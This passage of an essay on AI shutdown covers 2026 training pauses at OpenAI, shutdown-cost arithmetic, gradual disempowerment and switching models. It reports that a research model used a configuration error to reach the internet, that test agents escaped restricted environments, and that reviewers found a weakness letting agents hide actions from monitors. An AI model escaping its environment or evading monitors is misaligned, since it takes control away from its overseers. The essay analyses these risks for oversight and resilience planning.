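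Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training runs remained on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28, after meeting new safety requirements. It had also announced on August 7 that it was delaying Astra because of the model's skill at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3.

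In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. This second pause has also ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on October 1. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the company now bars its most advanced models from accessing the internet during training.

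The September pause was broader than the one in August, but customers seem to have kept their access, since the work that resumed on October 1 was training and internal use. OpenAI still held its developer conference on September 29, as a photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows.

Some agents evidently kept working too, because OpenAI had teams of them try to escape from its research systems before it resumed training. They found unknown flaws, got out of their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI says it repaired these flaws and found no easy way for the agents to have escaped without its monitors detecting them. The test was sensible, and people alone would probably have found less, but it means the company relied on agents to determine when it was safe to run agents.

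Outsiders have few ways to check the repairs. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese report on the August pause, cites sceptics who wondered whether safety could become a convenient excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such an excuse from a real safety concern.

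Both pauses show that a company can stop this kind of work for days or weeks without much harm to the public. Nobody was relying that month on a model OpenAI had not finished. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that new models would still come soon and that the pause would affect only later ones. The main drawback of a longer pause would be falling behind rivals. Anthropic argues that a company acting alone can pause immediately but will accomplish little beyond changing who is in the lead.

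### When shutting down becomes too expensive

People might leave a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) running because they could no longer manage without it. This could happen even if the AI did not resist being switched off, though discussions of the danger often focus on such resistance. Hospitals, payments and water supplies might depend on work that only the AI could do. Shutting it down would then hurt people the same day, whereas the harm from leaving it on would be uncertain and might be years away.

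The argument is easier to see with numbers. Suppose officials think there is a probability *p* that a system is misaligned and will eventually do damage *D*. Shutting it down would cost *C*. If they compare the expected costs, they will shut it down when

p > C/D

Assume that *D* is $100 billion. In the system's first year few people use it, and a shutdown would cost $100 million, so the officials should act if they are more than 0.1 per cent sure. Five years later a shutdown would cost $20 billion, and they would need to be more than 20 per cent sure. Evidence that made them 5 per cent sure would justify a shutdown in the first year but not five years later.

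If a simpler substitute could do enough of the work to reduce the cost of a shutdown to $4 billion, the threshold would fall to 4 per cent, and officials who were 5 per cent sure would then switch the AI off.

One objection is that a system more people depend on could also do more damage, and if *C* and *D* grew in proportion, the threshold would stay the same. The arithmetic is right, but in practice officials can be sure of the harm a shutdown would cause and will be blamed for it, while experts may still disagree about the damage from the system. Waiting another month for better evidence will usually seem reasonable, and dependence can grow during that month too.

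People do sometimes accept the disruption of a shutdown. Ireland's health service switched off all its computers during a cyberattack in 2021, even though this harmed patients. But the attackers were already encrypting its data, so nobody doubted the threat. People would find it much harder to act on a suspicion about an AI that was still doing its job well.

### Losing influence without a takeover

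*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on any single AI turning against people. It points out that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people leverage, because workers can strike and officials can refuse orders. If AI takes over these roles, people lose that leverage, even though they may still own property and vote.

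The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money through AI might use it to influence laws, and governments that tax those companies would depend less on public support. Competition makes it hard to hold back, because a company or country that insists on human workers may fall behind those that don't. The paper concludes that people could permanently lose control of their future through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable.

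If Kulveit and colleagues are right, officials might themselves depend on AI for revenue and advice, which would give them less reason to ask what the public wanted. The argument about the cost of shutdown assumes instead that officials still answer to the public and simply face an unpleasant choice.

Critics reply that the paper underestimates what people could do with AI that served them faithfully. A voter could ask her own AI which policies would weaken her position, and citizens could use such advice to organise. Legal rights also give people some power even when they have no leverage at work. Pensioners have no labour to withdraw, yet politicians in many democracies take great care not to offend them.

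Pensioners are a good example, but their votes matter in states that still depend on working people. Countries that depend on oil revenue are perhaps closer to the situation the paper warns about, since many of their governments need little from their citizens and give them little say. Norway is an exception, and it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on the institutions people establish before they lose their leverage. Faithful AI advisers would help each user see the problem, but the users would still have to act together, and a company's AI would serve the company. The paper's prediction remains speculative, and no country is yet close enough to the situation it describes to test the prediction.

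### Switching to another model

The most practical answer to the problem of shutdown is to replace the AI with another. A company could move its agents' work to an older model or to a rival developer's. Users of Claude Fable 5 could switch models when Anthropic withdrew it in June 2026, and Hugging Face's staff did so during their investigation in July.

An older model may not be able to do the work. Anthropic quotes measurements by METR in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, while Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later, had the same success rate on tasks that take a person 12 hours. A company that went back to the older model would have to divide its larger tasks into small ones, and its staff would have to resume much of the planning.

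If an AI supplier has to stop, its rivals may have good enough models but too little spare capacity to take over its work. Suppose one supplier does 40 per cent of all agent work and two others do 30 per cent each, and that each of the two could increase its work by a quarter. If the first supplier stopped, the others could take on only 15 of its 40 percentage points, leaving a quarter of all agent work without a supplier. A customer who had tested switching when demand was low might find it impossible when everyone else was trying to switch too.

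The substitute may also have the same fault. Node.js, which does much the same job as Bun, also uses Brotli, so a company that moved from Bun to Node.js to escape an attack on the Brotli flaw would have been no safer. AI models could likewise share faults if their developers trained them on similar data or by similar methods. An older model from the same company is an especially doubtful substitute, since the misalignment may have been there for years before anyone noticed.

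This becomes more likely as AI does more of the work of building AI. Anthropic says Claude now leads 26 per cent of its research and development, where leading means doing most of a task while a person supervises. The company acknowledges that small misalignments could compound if models came to build their own successors. Staff who wanted a model without such a fault would then need to know when it first appeared, and how much of the later code, tests and monitoring came from models that had it. A substitute that people can check independently, like the simple controller in Sha's Simplex architecture, avoids much of this difficulty, but it is unlikely to do everything the agents did.

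### New dependants and new staff

Most of this work is also recent, which is some comfort. Few people depend on a function in its first months, so stopping it then is easy, as it was for OpenAI. But people can quickly come to depend on a new system when it replaces a part already in use. Sumner merged the Rust version of Bun on May 14, 2026, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began to use it on June 17. Within five weeks, many programmers were relying on code that Claude had written that spring, most of them without having decided to. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison confirmed it by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer.

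They could still have gone back, because the last Zig version worked and the people who wrote it were still there. Each new feature in the Rust version will make going back more expensive. A company that wants to keep this option has to decide how long to maintain the old version, and pay for that maintenance while nobody seems to need it.

People can also be trained to take over some of the work, which is more realistic for programming than for most of the functions described so far. Many people already know how to program, the subject is widely taught, and a program can be read at a person's own pace. A reserve of the kind that RAND's commentary proposed could include engineers who know a few essential programs well. They would need to repair those programs regularly without AI, because reading about a program does little to prepare someone to fix it under pressure.

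Suppose a bank keeps 12 such engineers for a payment system of 300,000 lines. At the reading rate assumed earlier, they would need about six weeks to read all of it, and could then keep up with modest changes. However well they knew the code, they could not replace agents that approve payments or sort alerts every second. They also could not help much if the agents had rewritten the system since the engineers last read it.
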